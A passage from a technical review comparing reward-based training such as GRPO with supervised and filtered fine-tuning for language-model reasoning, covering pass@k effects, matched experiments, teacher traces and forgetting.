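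The researchers then split the traces into sentences, grouped similar sentences into 2,000 clusters, and treated each trace as a path from cluster to cluster. The number of visits fell roughly exponentially from the most visited cluster to the least. Reward training made this decline about 2.5 times as steep, so the model relied more on a small set of steps. SFT reduced it to about a third of its original steepness.

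The SFT models here learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, which included solutions that the base models rarely or never wrote. The result does not apply to filtered fine-tuning on a model's own traces. In Zhu and colleagues' success-only run, reinforcing the model's own correct answers reduced variety more than GRPO did.

### Why rare correct traces disappear

In *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that rare traces can disappear even with exact gradients. They model reasoning as a Markov chain, in which each step depends only on the one before. Some steps are common and others very unlikely. For example, a model comparing two numbers might usually read the digits from left to right and only occasionally do arithmetic. Reading the digits is enough to compare 3.9 with 3.11, but comparing 0.8 + 3.1 with 2.11 + 1.0 requires addition first.

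Bu and colleagues prove that REINFORCE, filtered fine-tuning, PPO and GRPO eventually push the probability of every rare but valid trace arbitrarily close to zero, so the model can no longer solve questions that need those traces. As in the shared-style example, the model in their proof makes one choice for many questions, so training shifts probability towards the method that succeeds more often overall. Skipping easy questions or penalising movement away from the base model preserves the rare traces. The researchers caution against applying their results directly to large models, which can adapt their method to the question.

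Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, gives an explanation based on finite samples. If the base model has a 1% pass rate on a problem, at least one of 256 attempts will be correct about 92% of the time. But a training group of eight samples will contain no correct trace about 92% of the time, and GRPO then learns nothing from that group. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the shared parameters and make the model's outputs less varied, so the model may stop producing the rare correct trace before training has reinforced it.

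To protect such problems, Zhou changes the training signal. If the base model fails all eight attempts at a problem, a penalty for departing from the base model replaces the reward for that problem. Across three runs on Omni-MATH, this improved both pass@1 and success with many samples compared with ordinary GRPO. The penalty has to start early, because it uses the trained model's own samples and can't recover a trace that the model no longer produces.

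### The case that reward training can reach new problems

Chen and colleagues accept that pass@256 often falls but dispute what Yue and colleagues infer from it. A problem with a pass rate of one in eight already has a pass@256 of almost 1. Further training on it can barely raise that score, but it can make the model's answers less varied and worsen its performance on other problems. In their run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training from the 5th to the 20th pass over the data raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

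They also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total it could solve fell. This is evidence that the falling total hid real gains, but it does not show that the new solutions were absent from the base model. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average would still fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time.

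Their method gives most of the weight to problems with no successes and drops those with many. It matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, raising it from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025. Its pass@1 was somewhat lower than GRPO's, for example 37.1% compared with 39.6% on OlympiadBench. MaxRL also preserved pass@k better than GRPO did.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes a mechanism for genuine gains. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so small improvements in each step compound. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each right 70% of the time, its pass rate is about 0.08%, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is only 18%. If practice on easier problems raised the accuracy of each step to 90%, the pass rate would rise to 12%. The model would then sometimes solve a problem it had almost never solved before, without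 having learned any new kind of step. On this account, both sides are partly right, because the base model can already do the individual steps and training adds the ability to combine them reliably.

If the model still cannot solve a problem after such practice, correct traces must come from another source. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined reward training with a small amount of supervision in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they used 256 samples per problem to find problems the model could barely solve or could not solve at all. They ran SFT on teacher traces for 20 of those problems, then trained with GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty.

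Across five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, ordinary reward training lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, which supports Yue and colleagues' account of standard training. The combined method raised it by 9.8 points, which shows that the limit is not fixed, although half of the teacher's traces in each round solved problems that the model had failed 256 times.

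## Which does better when both use the model's own samples?

Reward training usually does better when both methods learn from the model's own samples, but its lead varies widely. In a carefully matched test, GRPO beat filtered fine-tuning on traces collected once by 8 to 11 points. When filtered fine-tuning used new traces collected throughout training, most results ranged from a wide lead for GRPO to a near tie, though filtered fine-tuning was clearly ahead in a few.

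### A matched test on counting problems

GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its samples pass or all fail, so in effect it selects problems of intermediate difficulty. Chaudhry asked whether this selection explains GRPO's advantage. If it does, filtered fine-tuning should match GRPO when trained on the same selection of problems.

A program generated the problems. Each one is to filter and transform a range of integers, then compute a single number from the result. One hard example is to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones, then keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse their digits and find the median, using the lower of the two middle values. The answer is 652.

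Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, using LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. The three training sets were 100 easy problems, 100 problems of mixed difficulty, and a curated set of the 73 mixed problems that the untrained model solved only some of the time. Chaudhry ran each method on each set with three random seeds. The main test set had 300 new problems, 100 each of easy, medium and hard difficulty for the untrained model.

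On the easy and mixed sets, each method had 19,200 samples. Filtered fine-tuning drew all of them from the untrained model at the start, while GRPO drew 64 from the current model at each of 300 steps. On the curated set, filtered fine-tuning had 14,016 samples because there were fewer problems. Filtered fine-tuning made far more updates than GRPO on every set (6,920 versus 300 on the easy set, for example) because it went over its traces several times.

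The hyperparameter search favoured filtered fine-tuning. For each training set, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes, 27 runs in all, and kept the best on a validation set. For GRPO, Chaudhry used a recipe from earlier work on the same task, with no search. Chaudhry also registered the hypotheses, predictions and success criterion before any training run. A difference counted if it was more than twice the pooled standard deviation across seeds and had the same sign on a second test set of longer problems.

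| Training set | Filtered fine-tuning | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

The figures are percentages of test problems solved under greedy decoding. All three comparisons met the criterion. The untrained model scored 67.3%, so filtered fine-tuning barely changed greedy accuracy, and GRPO's lead over fine-tuning was about as large as GRPO's total gain from training.

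Hard problems accounted for 85% of that gain after training on the mixed set and 76% after training on the curated set. The untrained model solved 29% of the hard test problems, the filtered models solved between 23% and 30%, and the model trained with GRPO on the mixed set solved 58%. On easy problems, all the trained models scored between 92% and 97%.

Chaudhry predicted that curation would recover most of GRPO's advantage. Instead, filtered fine-tuning did slightly worse on the curated set than on the mixed one. Problem selection, at least in the form Chaudhry tested, therefore does not explain GRPO's lead.

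### Controls and complications

Two control runs used the GRPO recipe on the mixed set but gave rewards that ignored correctness. Greedy accuracy fell to 47.7% with random rewards, and to 63.7% with a reward for any explicit final answer within the token limit, right or wrong. Each control had only one seed, but the drops suggest that GRPO's gain in greedy accuracy depends on rewarding correct answers.

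The picture is less clear under ordinary sampling, where GRPO's lead on the mixed set was 22.7 points.

| Model | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.3 | 42.5 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, mixed set | 69.6 | 54.4 |
| GRPO, mixed set | 78.8 | 77.1 |
| Format-only reward | 63.7 | 60.3 |
| Random reward | 47.7 | 33.6 |

The filtered model lost 15 points when it sampled instead of taking the most probable token, while GRPO lost less than 2. This fits their objectives, since filtered fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a spread of sampled traces and GRPO does not. But the format-only reward also brought sampled accuracy close to greedy accuracy, and its sampled accuracy was higher than any filtered model's. Some of GRPO's gain in sampled accuracy may therefore come from stating an answer reliably and stopping in time. The same applies to GSM8K, where the format-only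 model scored 93.2% and the GRPO models scored between 92.7% and 93.3%.

Neither method increased the number of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Of 100 test problems, the untrained model solved 98%, the GRPO models about 96% and the filtered models between 94% and 96%. GRPO made the model reliably solve problems it had previously solved only occasionally, much as Yue and colleagues found on competition mathematics.

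The token limit complicates the comparison. GRPO's traces were longer, and between 1.3% and 10.3% of them, depending on the run, reached the limit and scored zero, compared with at most 3.3% for the filtered models. Chaudhry recalculated the results under the worst case for GRPO, counting every cut-off trace from filtered fine-tuning as right and every one from GRPO as wrong. GRPO still led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On the longer problems, the limit cut off between 20% and 55% of GRPO's traces, too many to draw conclusions about accuracy there. Doubling the limit at test time widened GRPO's lead on the curated set to 15.0 points on the main test and 11.5 on the longer problems, so the original limit probably reduced the measured lead.

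Filtered fine-tuning also needed a correction, because the first version left the end-of-text marker out of the loss and the share of validation traces that hit the length limit rose to 36%. Chaudhry restarted the tuning runs with the marker included. Comparing GRPO with the uncorrected baseline could easily have exaggerated its lead.

### Three rounds instead of one

Chaudhry then ran three rounds of the filter on the curated set, drawing 64 samples per problem in each round. The second and third rounds used the newly trained model. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, which cut GRPO's lead from 10.9 points to 7.7.

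The three-round version also trained on more traces and made more updates, so the 3.2-point gain is not purely the effect of fresher traces. The gain is also only a little larger than the change of up to 2.3 points that Chaudhry saw when evaluating the same model on a different machine. The remaining 7.7 points combine the effects of several differences, including GRPO's use of failures, 300 refreshes, higher learning rate and larger number of samples.

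The study covers one type of problem and one base model. Chaudhry added the comparisons on the easy and mixed sets, the only ones with equal numbers of samples, after seeing the test results. They still help to rule out extra samples as the explanation for GRPO's lead in the registered comparison on the curated set, since its lead was similar without them. The study did not cap the number of traces per problem, which may have widened GRPO's lead.

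### Fresh traces in every batch

In 2024, *DeepSeekMath* compared three training methods that differed in how often they refreshed the samples and how they weighted them. Online RFT, a version of filtered fine-tuning that samples from the current model throughout training, clearly beat the one-off version on two benchmarks. GRPO then beat online RFT, but the difference in objective may not be the only reason, because GRPO used graded scores from a learned reward model, while online RFT used a rule to decide which traces to keep.

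Xiong and colleagues used the same pass-or-fail verifier for all their methods. Each batch had 1,024 problems from a collection of about 860,000, with four samples per problem. RAFT kept the passing traces from each batch and fine-tuned the model on them before sampling again. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 samples per test problem.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct |
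|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models and beat PPO and REINFORCE. Plain RAFT trailed GRPO by 4.0 points on the Qwen model and 2.5 on the Llama model, but it nearly matched PPO on Qwen and beat REINFORCE on Llama. So on Llama, ignoring failing traces worked better than REINFORCE, which simply gave them a reward of −1. The table doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point are hard to interpret.

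RAFT++ corrects for stale traces when the trainer makes several updates from one batch. It compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the trace:

$$s_t = \frac{p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)}.$$

For each token in a passing trace, it then maximises

$$\min\big(s_t,\ \text{clip}(s_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\big),$$

where clip holds the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.5 when the model wrote it. Plain RAFT gives the gradient of its log-probability a weight of 1 throughout. RAFT++ gives it a weight of 1.1 when the probability has risen to 0.55 and a weight of 0 once it passes 0.6. If earlier updates have lowered the probability to 0.4, the weight is 0.8.

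The ratio brings RAFT++ closer to policy optimisation. For whole traces, weighting old samples by the ratio recovers the gradient of the current pass rate exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\nabla\,\text{pass}_\theta(x).$$

RAFT++ applies the importance-sampling ratio token by token, which is only an approximation. Still, it is better described as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0 and clipped updates than as maximum likelihood on a fixed batch. Its near tie with GRPO is good evidence that a method can do well without training on failures. Plain RAFT, which is the relevant test of the likelihood objective itself, scored a few points lower.

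When Xiong and colleagues added the ratio without clipping, the Qwen model's training reward fell below that of plain RAFT. They suggest that clipping matters on the rare occasions when a probability has moved far from its old value, because an unclipped update can then do a lot of damage.

Because RAFT++ led GRPO early in training, a shorter run could have put it ahead.

### Successes alone, or successes and failures?

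Samineni and colleagues compared GRPO with two forms of repeated fine-tuning on fresh samples. The first raised the probability of passing traces, and the second also lowered the probability of failing ones. They argue that GRPO reduces to the second form if there is no penalty for drifting from the reference model, no update reaches the clipping limit, and every token in a trace has the same weight.

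The reduction shows how simple GRPO's update is, but a method that lowers the probability of failing traces is not supervised learning in the ordinary sense. The reduced version also gives passing and failing traces the same weight, whereas GRPO weights each passing trace more heavily than each failing one when the pass rate is below one half, and less heavily when it is above.

| Model and problems | GRPO | Successes only | Successes and failures |
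|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9 | 51.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2 | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GSM8K | 62.0 | 57.3 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 84.6 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7 | 44.0 | 37.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | 53.6 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Countdown | 56.0 | 56.9 | 54.9 |

On GSM8K, training on successes alone trailed GRPO by 3 to 5 points on all four models, and adding failures closed at least a third of the gap on each. On Countdown, a number game, training on successes alone trailed GRPO by 18 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model but led by 6 on the smaller one. Most of that lead came from GRPO's drift penalty, which the fine-tuning methods did not have. Without it, GRPO scored 42.4% on the smaller model.

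Training only on failures worked on GSM8K, but both Qwen models scored zero on Countdown when trained this way. Before training, they solved almost no Countdown problems, so lowering the probability of wrong traces presumably raised mostly the probability of other wrong traces.

In one case, supervised training did better than GRPO on a different benchmark from the one used for training. After training on GSM8K, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 48.6% on MATH-500 with supervised training on successes alone and 34.0% with GRPO, compared with 40.8% before training. The 1-billion-parameter model did better with GRPO, scoring 33.0% compared with 25.4% for successes alone.

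*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) is about forgetting, but it also compares REINFORCE with GRPO, training two models with each method on three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), answering knowledge questions (MMLU) and Countdown. Its REINFORCE used rewards of 1 and 0 with no baseline, so failing traces had no weight and the method was equivalent to filtered fine-tuning with fresh samples at every step. The table shows the gain in accuracy from training.

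| Model and task | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, IFEval | 17.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MMLU | 8.6 | 14.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Countdown | 7.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, IFEval | 5.7 | 17.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, MMLU | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 11.9 | 29.2 |

GRPO gained more than REINFORCE in all six cases. Both methods used fresh samples, and their average updates on a single problem have the same direction, so neither stale traces nor a different target can explain the gap. GRPO may have done better because its baseline makes the update less noisy, which matters with only five samples per problem, and because its normalisation gives more weight to problems with extreme pass rates. Training also lasted only two passes over the data, so REINFORCE may just have been slower to improve.

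### A task where every step can be checked

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) matched the two methods even more closely in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. Both drew four fresh traces per problem and used the same problems, batch size, optimiser and drift penalty. Filtered fine-tuning discarded the failing traces and trained on the rest.

One experiment used an artificial language with 20 letters and rules such as "q can become nd", "s can become iq" and "a can become qs". The model, a small transformer, has to shrink a string to a single letter by applying the rules in reverse. From "ndiq", it can replace "nd" with "q", then "iq" with "s", and finally "qs" with "a". It first learned single replacements from random examples.

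Each answer was limited to 256 tokens. On harder problems, a solution made of single replacements would not fit, so the model had to find shortcuts, such as replacing "nds" with "a" in one step. The verifier checked only the format and the final letter, so a trace with an invalid shortcut could still pass.

Filtered fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off. GRPO started more slowly but kept improving, and its lead was largest on the hardest problems. In the two hardest groups, the untrained model had solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem, while the GRPO model solved some within 16 attempts. Both trained models used many shortcuts, but most of the filtered model's were invalid, while a growing share of the GRPO model's were valid.

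Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by GRPO's comparison of passing and failing traces. Suppose that $n$ of $G$ traces pass, and that a particular shortcut appears in $k^+$ of the passing traces and $k^-$ of the failing ones. Adding up the advantages of the traces that contain it gives

$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right).$$

Suppose two of four traces pass, and an invalid shortcut appears in one passing trace and both failing ones. GRPO's normalised advantage is +1 for each passing trace and −1 for each failing trace, so the three traces with the shortcut sum to 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and GRPO discourages the shortcut. Filtered fine-tuning discards the failing traces and trains on all the text of the passing ones, including the shortcut.

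On average, however, filtered fine-tuning would also discourage this shortcut. If the shortcut appears in three-quarters of the model's traces but only half of the training targets, imitation lowers its frequency. Abdulsalam and colleagues acknowledge that the two updates agree in the limit of many samples and small steps. Their explanation therefore depends on the noise in groups of four, where a shortcut can pass the filter by chance and the loss then reinforces it.

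GRPO's weighting of problems may also have contributed to its lead. A lone success among four samples gets an advantage of 1.73, while each of three successes gets 0.58. Filtered fine-tuning gives every passing trace the same weight, so it puts less emphasis on hard problems, where GRPO's lead was largest. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of learning from failed samples. The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits, but only with GRPO, so it is unclear whether GRPO's lead would hold on a larger pretrained model.

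### Which differences explain the results?

The evidence is most direct for the effect of refreshing the traces. Refreshing them improved accuracy in *DeepSeekMath* and, less certainly, in Chaudhry's three-round experiment. Zhao and colleagues found that their length-limited fine-tuning lost much of its accuracy when they collected traces in large batches instead of at every step.

Refreshing the traces has an even clearer effect on forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned models on their own correct traces, collected once, and measured how much accuracy the models lost on other tasks, on average. After training on MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost 34.6 points and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct lost 14.0, compared with 0.3 and 0.5 under GRPO. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting but also the gain on the target task. When the researchers collected new traces at the start of each pass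 over the data, two Qwen models reached high accuracy on the target task with little or no forgetting. Models trained with REINFORCE also forgot little, and removing GRPO's drift penalty made little difference in most cases. Fresh traces therefore explain most of this effect, and developers can benefit without refreshing them at every step.

Samineni and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of training on failing traces, because they added them to an otherwise similar procedure. Accuracy rose in five of the seven comparisons above and fell in two, with changes ranging from −6 to +12 points. Failing traces therefore help on some tasks but not all, and RAFT++ nearly matches GRPO without them.

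Xiong and colleagues' ablation isolates the effect of clipping fairly well. The full step from RAFT to RAFT++ added 3.8 points on the Qwen model and 1.7 on the Llama model, and the ratio did not help without clipping. But clipping can't explain Chaudhry's result, because GRPO made only one update per batch there and so had no stale samples to correct for.

Tuning probably doesn't explain GRPO's lead in Chaudhry's study, because only filtered fine-tuning had its settings searched. On the mixed set, validation scores ranged from 57% to 67% across the nine settings, so the choice mattered. The role of tuning is harder to judge in Xiong and colleagues' study, because they say in one place that RAFT and RAFT++ used GRPO's settings and in another that they tuned every method to its best performance.

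The effect of the number of training problems remains untested. In Chaudhry's runs on the 100-problem sets, GRPO sampled new traces for each problem about 24 times, while filtered fine-tuning repeated the same traces for four or eight passes. Xiong and colleagues could train for more than 800 batches before repeating a problem. Traces sampled only once may be especially easy to memorise when the problem set is small, which would widen GRPO's lead. Testing this would require varying the number of problems while holding fixed how often traces are resampled. Chaudhry's setup would suit such a test, but the compute budget was too small for filtered fine-tuning with new traces at every step.

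## Which does better when the traces come from a stronger model or a person?

Neither method consistently does better when the traces come from a stronger model or a person. On one diagnosis benchmark, SFT on 1,200 correct answers beat reward training by about 50 points. Reward training did better in other comparisons, where SFT either hardly improved the model or improved it on the new task but damaged skills it already had.

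A teacher's traces can contain facts and methods that the model lacks. Reward training can't supply these, because it only reinforces what the model already writes occasionally. But a teacher's traces differ greatly from what the model would write, so filtered fine-tuning on them isn't equivalent to REINFORCE even for the first step. The model also has to change its wording, layout and habits along with its reasoning.

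The two methods also learn from different sources here, SFT from the teacher and reward training from the verifier. If one does better, the reason may be its source of information rather than its objective.

### Results in favour of reward training

The best-known comparison is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which used an arithmetic card game and a visual navigation task. When the rules or images differed from those in training, the reward-trained models adapted, while the SFT models seemed to have memorised the training rules. But the reward training started from a model that had already gone through SFT, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilise the output format.

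Later that year, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traced much of this failure to training prompts that always used the same template. Varied prompts let SFT models follow instructions they had not seen before. When the targets also included worked reasoning, SFT matched or beat reward training on the benchmarks tested, including puzzles harder than those in training.

SFT does not always beat reward training, even when its traces come from a much larger teacher. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Command R7B to follow instructions such as length limits and required keywords. They used outputs from GPT-OSS-120B for SFT and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B as a judge for reward training. The judge answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each response, and the reward was the share of items it marked as satisfied.

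| Training | IFEval | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.89 | 87.60 | 35.67 |
| SFT on the 120B model's outputs | 81.93 | 83.60 | 31.83 |
| Reward from the 20B judge | 84.20 | 89.60 | 39.33 |

Reward training led SFT by 2.3 points on IFEval, which measures instruction following, and by 6.0 and 7.5 points on the two mathematics tests. Its training data contained no mathematics, so its advantage was mainly in the skills the model kept. Reward training also benefited from a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the checklists. Dash and colleagues report a search over learning rates for reward training but give no settings for SFT, so a better-tuned SFT run might have lost less.

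*CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT and GRPO under more closely matched conditions, using abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation from incomplete evidence. Both methods started from the same models, used the same pool of tasks and answer format, and trained the same kind of added parameters. SFT imitated synthetic rationales, while this version of GRPO rewarded only correct final answers. The researchers then tested the models on 11 unseen tasks.

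SFT lowered the average scores of Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by about 0.4 points each, while GRPO raised them by 5.9 and 3.8 points, respectively. On the DeepSeek model, GRPO's average lead over SFT falls from 4.2 points to 1.9 if one task is excluded. In that task, identifying the culprit in murder mysteries, GRPO scored 56.4% and SFT scored 29.6%.

When SFT brings no improvement, the cause may be poor rationales more than a poor objective. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, SFT worked much better when the solutions were better.

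### Results in favour of demonstrations

Sagtani and Garg got the opposite result on their benchmark of faulty training runs. The model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reads settings and log excerpts and returns a structured answer with fault codes, computed quantities and corrected settings. A program gives partial credit for each part. In the pilot, the untrained model scored 0.311 on the hard test set, compared with 0.314 after 15 steps of GRPO and 0.785 after one pass of SFT.

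Fifteen steps is very few, so GRPO was run for 60. Another experiment tested whether GRPO could improve a model that had already gone through two passes of SFT.

| Training | Hard tasks | Tasks with changed wording and variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO, 60 steps | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT, two passes | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then GRPO for 60 steps | 0.830 | 0.858 |

On the task types chosen in advance, GRPO after SFT added 0.22 points out of 100 on the hard set (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51). On the changed tasks, it added 0.33 points (interval 0.02 to 0.68).

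Sagtani and Garg suggest that the errors left after SFT were too consistent across attempts for GRPO training to use. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that the SFT model had not fully solved, its three attempts got identical scores, which would leave no difference in reward for GRPO to train on.

These conditions favoured SFT. The demonstrations were perfect because the program that generated the tasks also wrote the answers. The task probably also depends on conventions, such as which code goes with which fault. A model can learn these directly from demonstrations, but only by trial and error from a score. GRPO was run only briefly, with one seed and a low learning rate. The result shows how much good demonstrations can help, but not that a longer GRPO run would fail.

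When developing DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI found that SFT on a stronger model's traces can make relatively small models reason better than direct reward training does. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding and reproduces it on problems with images. A likely reason is that a small model seldom produces the strategies in the stronger model's traces, so reward training has little to reinforce.

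GRPO ignores any problem on which every sample fails, while SFT on outside answers trains on those problems too. Lu and colleagues proposed that these hard problems cause SFT's poor results on unfamiliar data. To test this, they drew eight responses per training example from two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B. They called an example easy if all eight were correct, hard if all eight were wrong, and medium otherwise. The tasks were naming the object in a picture and locating an object from a description. The table shows average accuracy on test sets that differed from the training data.

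| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on everything | 56.5 | 57.6 |
| GRPO on everything | 58.3 | 59.5 |
| SFT on medium examples | 59.0 | 60.4 |
| SFT on easy and medium examples | 59.4 | 62.1 |

Removing the hard examples was enough for SFT to outperform GRPO. These examples made up only 13.5% of the data but produced much larger gradients than the others. Adding them back as 5% of the data lowered the 7B model's accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of objects, by 3.7 points.

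Most of these runs trained only a small number of added parameters. In runs that trained all parameters, GRPO beat SFT on medium examples by 5.6 points on ImageNet-R for the 3B model and tied with it for the 7B model.

Chaudhry also selected problems of intermediate difficulty for filtered fine-tuning, but this did not help. The two results are compatible because a model that writes its own training traces produces no correct traces for the problems it always fails, so the worst examples are already missing. Outside answers exist for those problems too, so a difficulty filter can remove the harmful examples.

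Another experiment by Lu and colleagues is more relevant here because it used reasoning traces rather than object labels. They trained on 6,400 verified traces from a large teacher model, GLM-4.5, and tested on six benchmarks.

| Training | 3B average | 7B average |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning on the model's own traces | 47.6 | 53.2 |
| GRPO | 48.1 | 53.1 |
| SFT on all teacher traces | 48.5 | 53.9 |
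| SFT on teacher traces for medium problems | 50.1 | 55.3 |

Plain SFT on the teacher's traces scored less than a point higher than GRPO. The difficulty filter mattered more than the choice between SFT and GRPO.

### A stronger teacher is not always a better one

If traces work less well when they differ from the model's own writing, traces from a weaker but more similar source might work better. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained the model with GRPO on mathematics, then fine-tuned the original model on correct traces from either the GRPO-trained version or a stronger model, Qwen3-14B.

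All three routes gave similar results on five mathematics benchmarks, averaging 50.9 for GRPO, 51.3 for SFT on the GRPO model's traces and 50.3 for SFT on Qwen3-14B's. But on 12 tasks outside mathematics, GRPO did best, followed by SFT on the GRPO model's traces and then SFT on Qwen3-14B's. A mixture of 70% GRPO-model traces and 30% Qwen3-14B traces generalised better than either source alone.

Part of this gap probably comes from formatting. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the untrained model scored 9.2%, GRPO 45.7% and SFT on Qwen3-14B's traces 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so 1.1% suggests that the checker couldn't read most of the answers.

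The comparison had also given SFT much less data. SFT used one correct trace per problem, about 15,000 in all, while GRPO sampled eight per problem. When Hou and colleagues trained SFT on 39,000 correct traces, as many as GRPO had used, it came close to GRPO outside mathematics. When they added 98,000 traces with wrong answers to match GRPO's total, SFT matched or slightly beat GRPO. The best mixture of this size generalised better than GRPO.

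The researchers had another model label each trace by solution method, and found 138 methods in all. Larger sets of traces contained more of the rare methods, and models trained on these sets used the rare methods more often and solved more questions with them.

These results weaken the claim that SFT can only memorise. But the best mixture took 90% of its traces from a model already trained with GRPO, so SFT was passing on the results of reward training rather than replacing it.

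Traces from a person can also be better training data than traces from a strong model. Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, trained Qwen3-8B to recognise mock politeness (polite wording with hostile intent) in the script of a Chinese television drama. They turned an expert's commentary into short structured traces and compared these with reasoning from a strong model, Kimi-K2.6. On the 253 items that Kimi-K2.6 could solve, training on the expert traces gave 55.6% accuracy, against 49.5% for the model's traces. Both sets had correct answers to the same questions, so the difference came from how the traces reached and presented those answers.

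### Why distant traces disturb other skills

The losses in mathematics in *Soft-SVeRL* are an example of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured forgetting by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use and then testing it on unrelated benchmarks. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between accuracy on the new task and earlier abilities. GRPO without a drift penalty left earlier abilities almost unchanged, whereas SFT substantially weakened them when it reached similar accuracy on the new task.

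Their explanation is that many different models can solve the new task, and some are much closer to the original than others. The running example shows this. Write $p_0$ for the old model and measure the distance of a new model $p$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

Every model in the table below has a pass rate of 1.

| Model | Distance from the old model |
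|---|---|
| Success-conditioned mix of A, B and C | 0.36 |
| Always writes B | 0.92 |
| Always writes A | 1.61 |
| Always writes C | 2.30 |
| Always writes a teacher's trace that the old model would write once in a million tries | 13.8 |

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all models that always pass, the success-conditioned distribution is the closest to the starting model. Its distance is −log 0.7, or 0.36, because it only removes D. SFT on outside traces moves the model to wherever the traces are, however far that is. The table also shows a drawback of staying close. The nearest model keeps B's verbosity, and the concise model that most users would prefer is more than four times as far away.

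Policy gradient has also been proved to reach the closest passing model that the architecture can represent, but the proof idealises training as a series of exact projections. In the running example, small policy-gradient steps overshoot by favouring B. At a pass rate of 0.99, the passing mix is about 0.50 from the old model, which is still far closer than the teacher's trace.

To test whether the divergence between the old and new models predicts forgetting, the researchers trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so the network could answer correctly in many ways. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned earlier. Divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. In the language models, the figure was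 71%. The researchers calculated divergence from the old model to the new one, the reverse of the formula above, but in the digit task that formula did nearly as well, at 93%.

Three further results suggest that the target matters more than the loss.

- In the digit task, the researchers worked out the labels that would solve it with the least movement. SFT on those labels forgot less than reward training did.
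- SFT on outputs from a reward-trained model gave the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as reward training itself.
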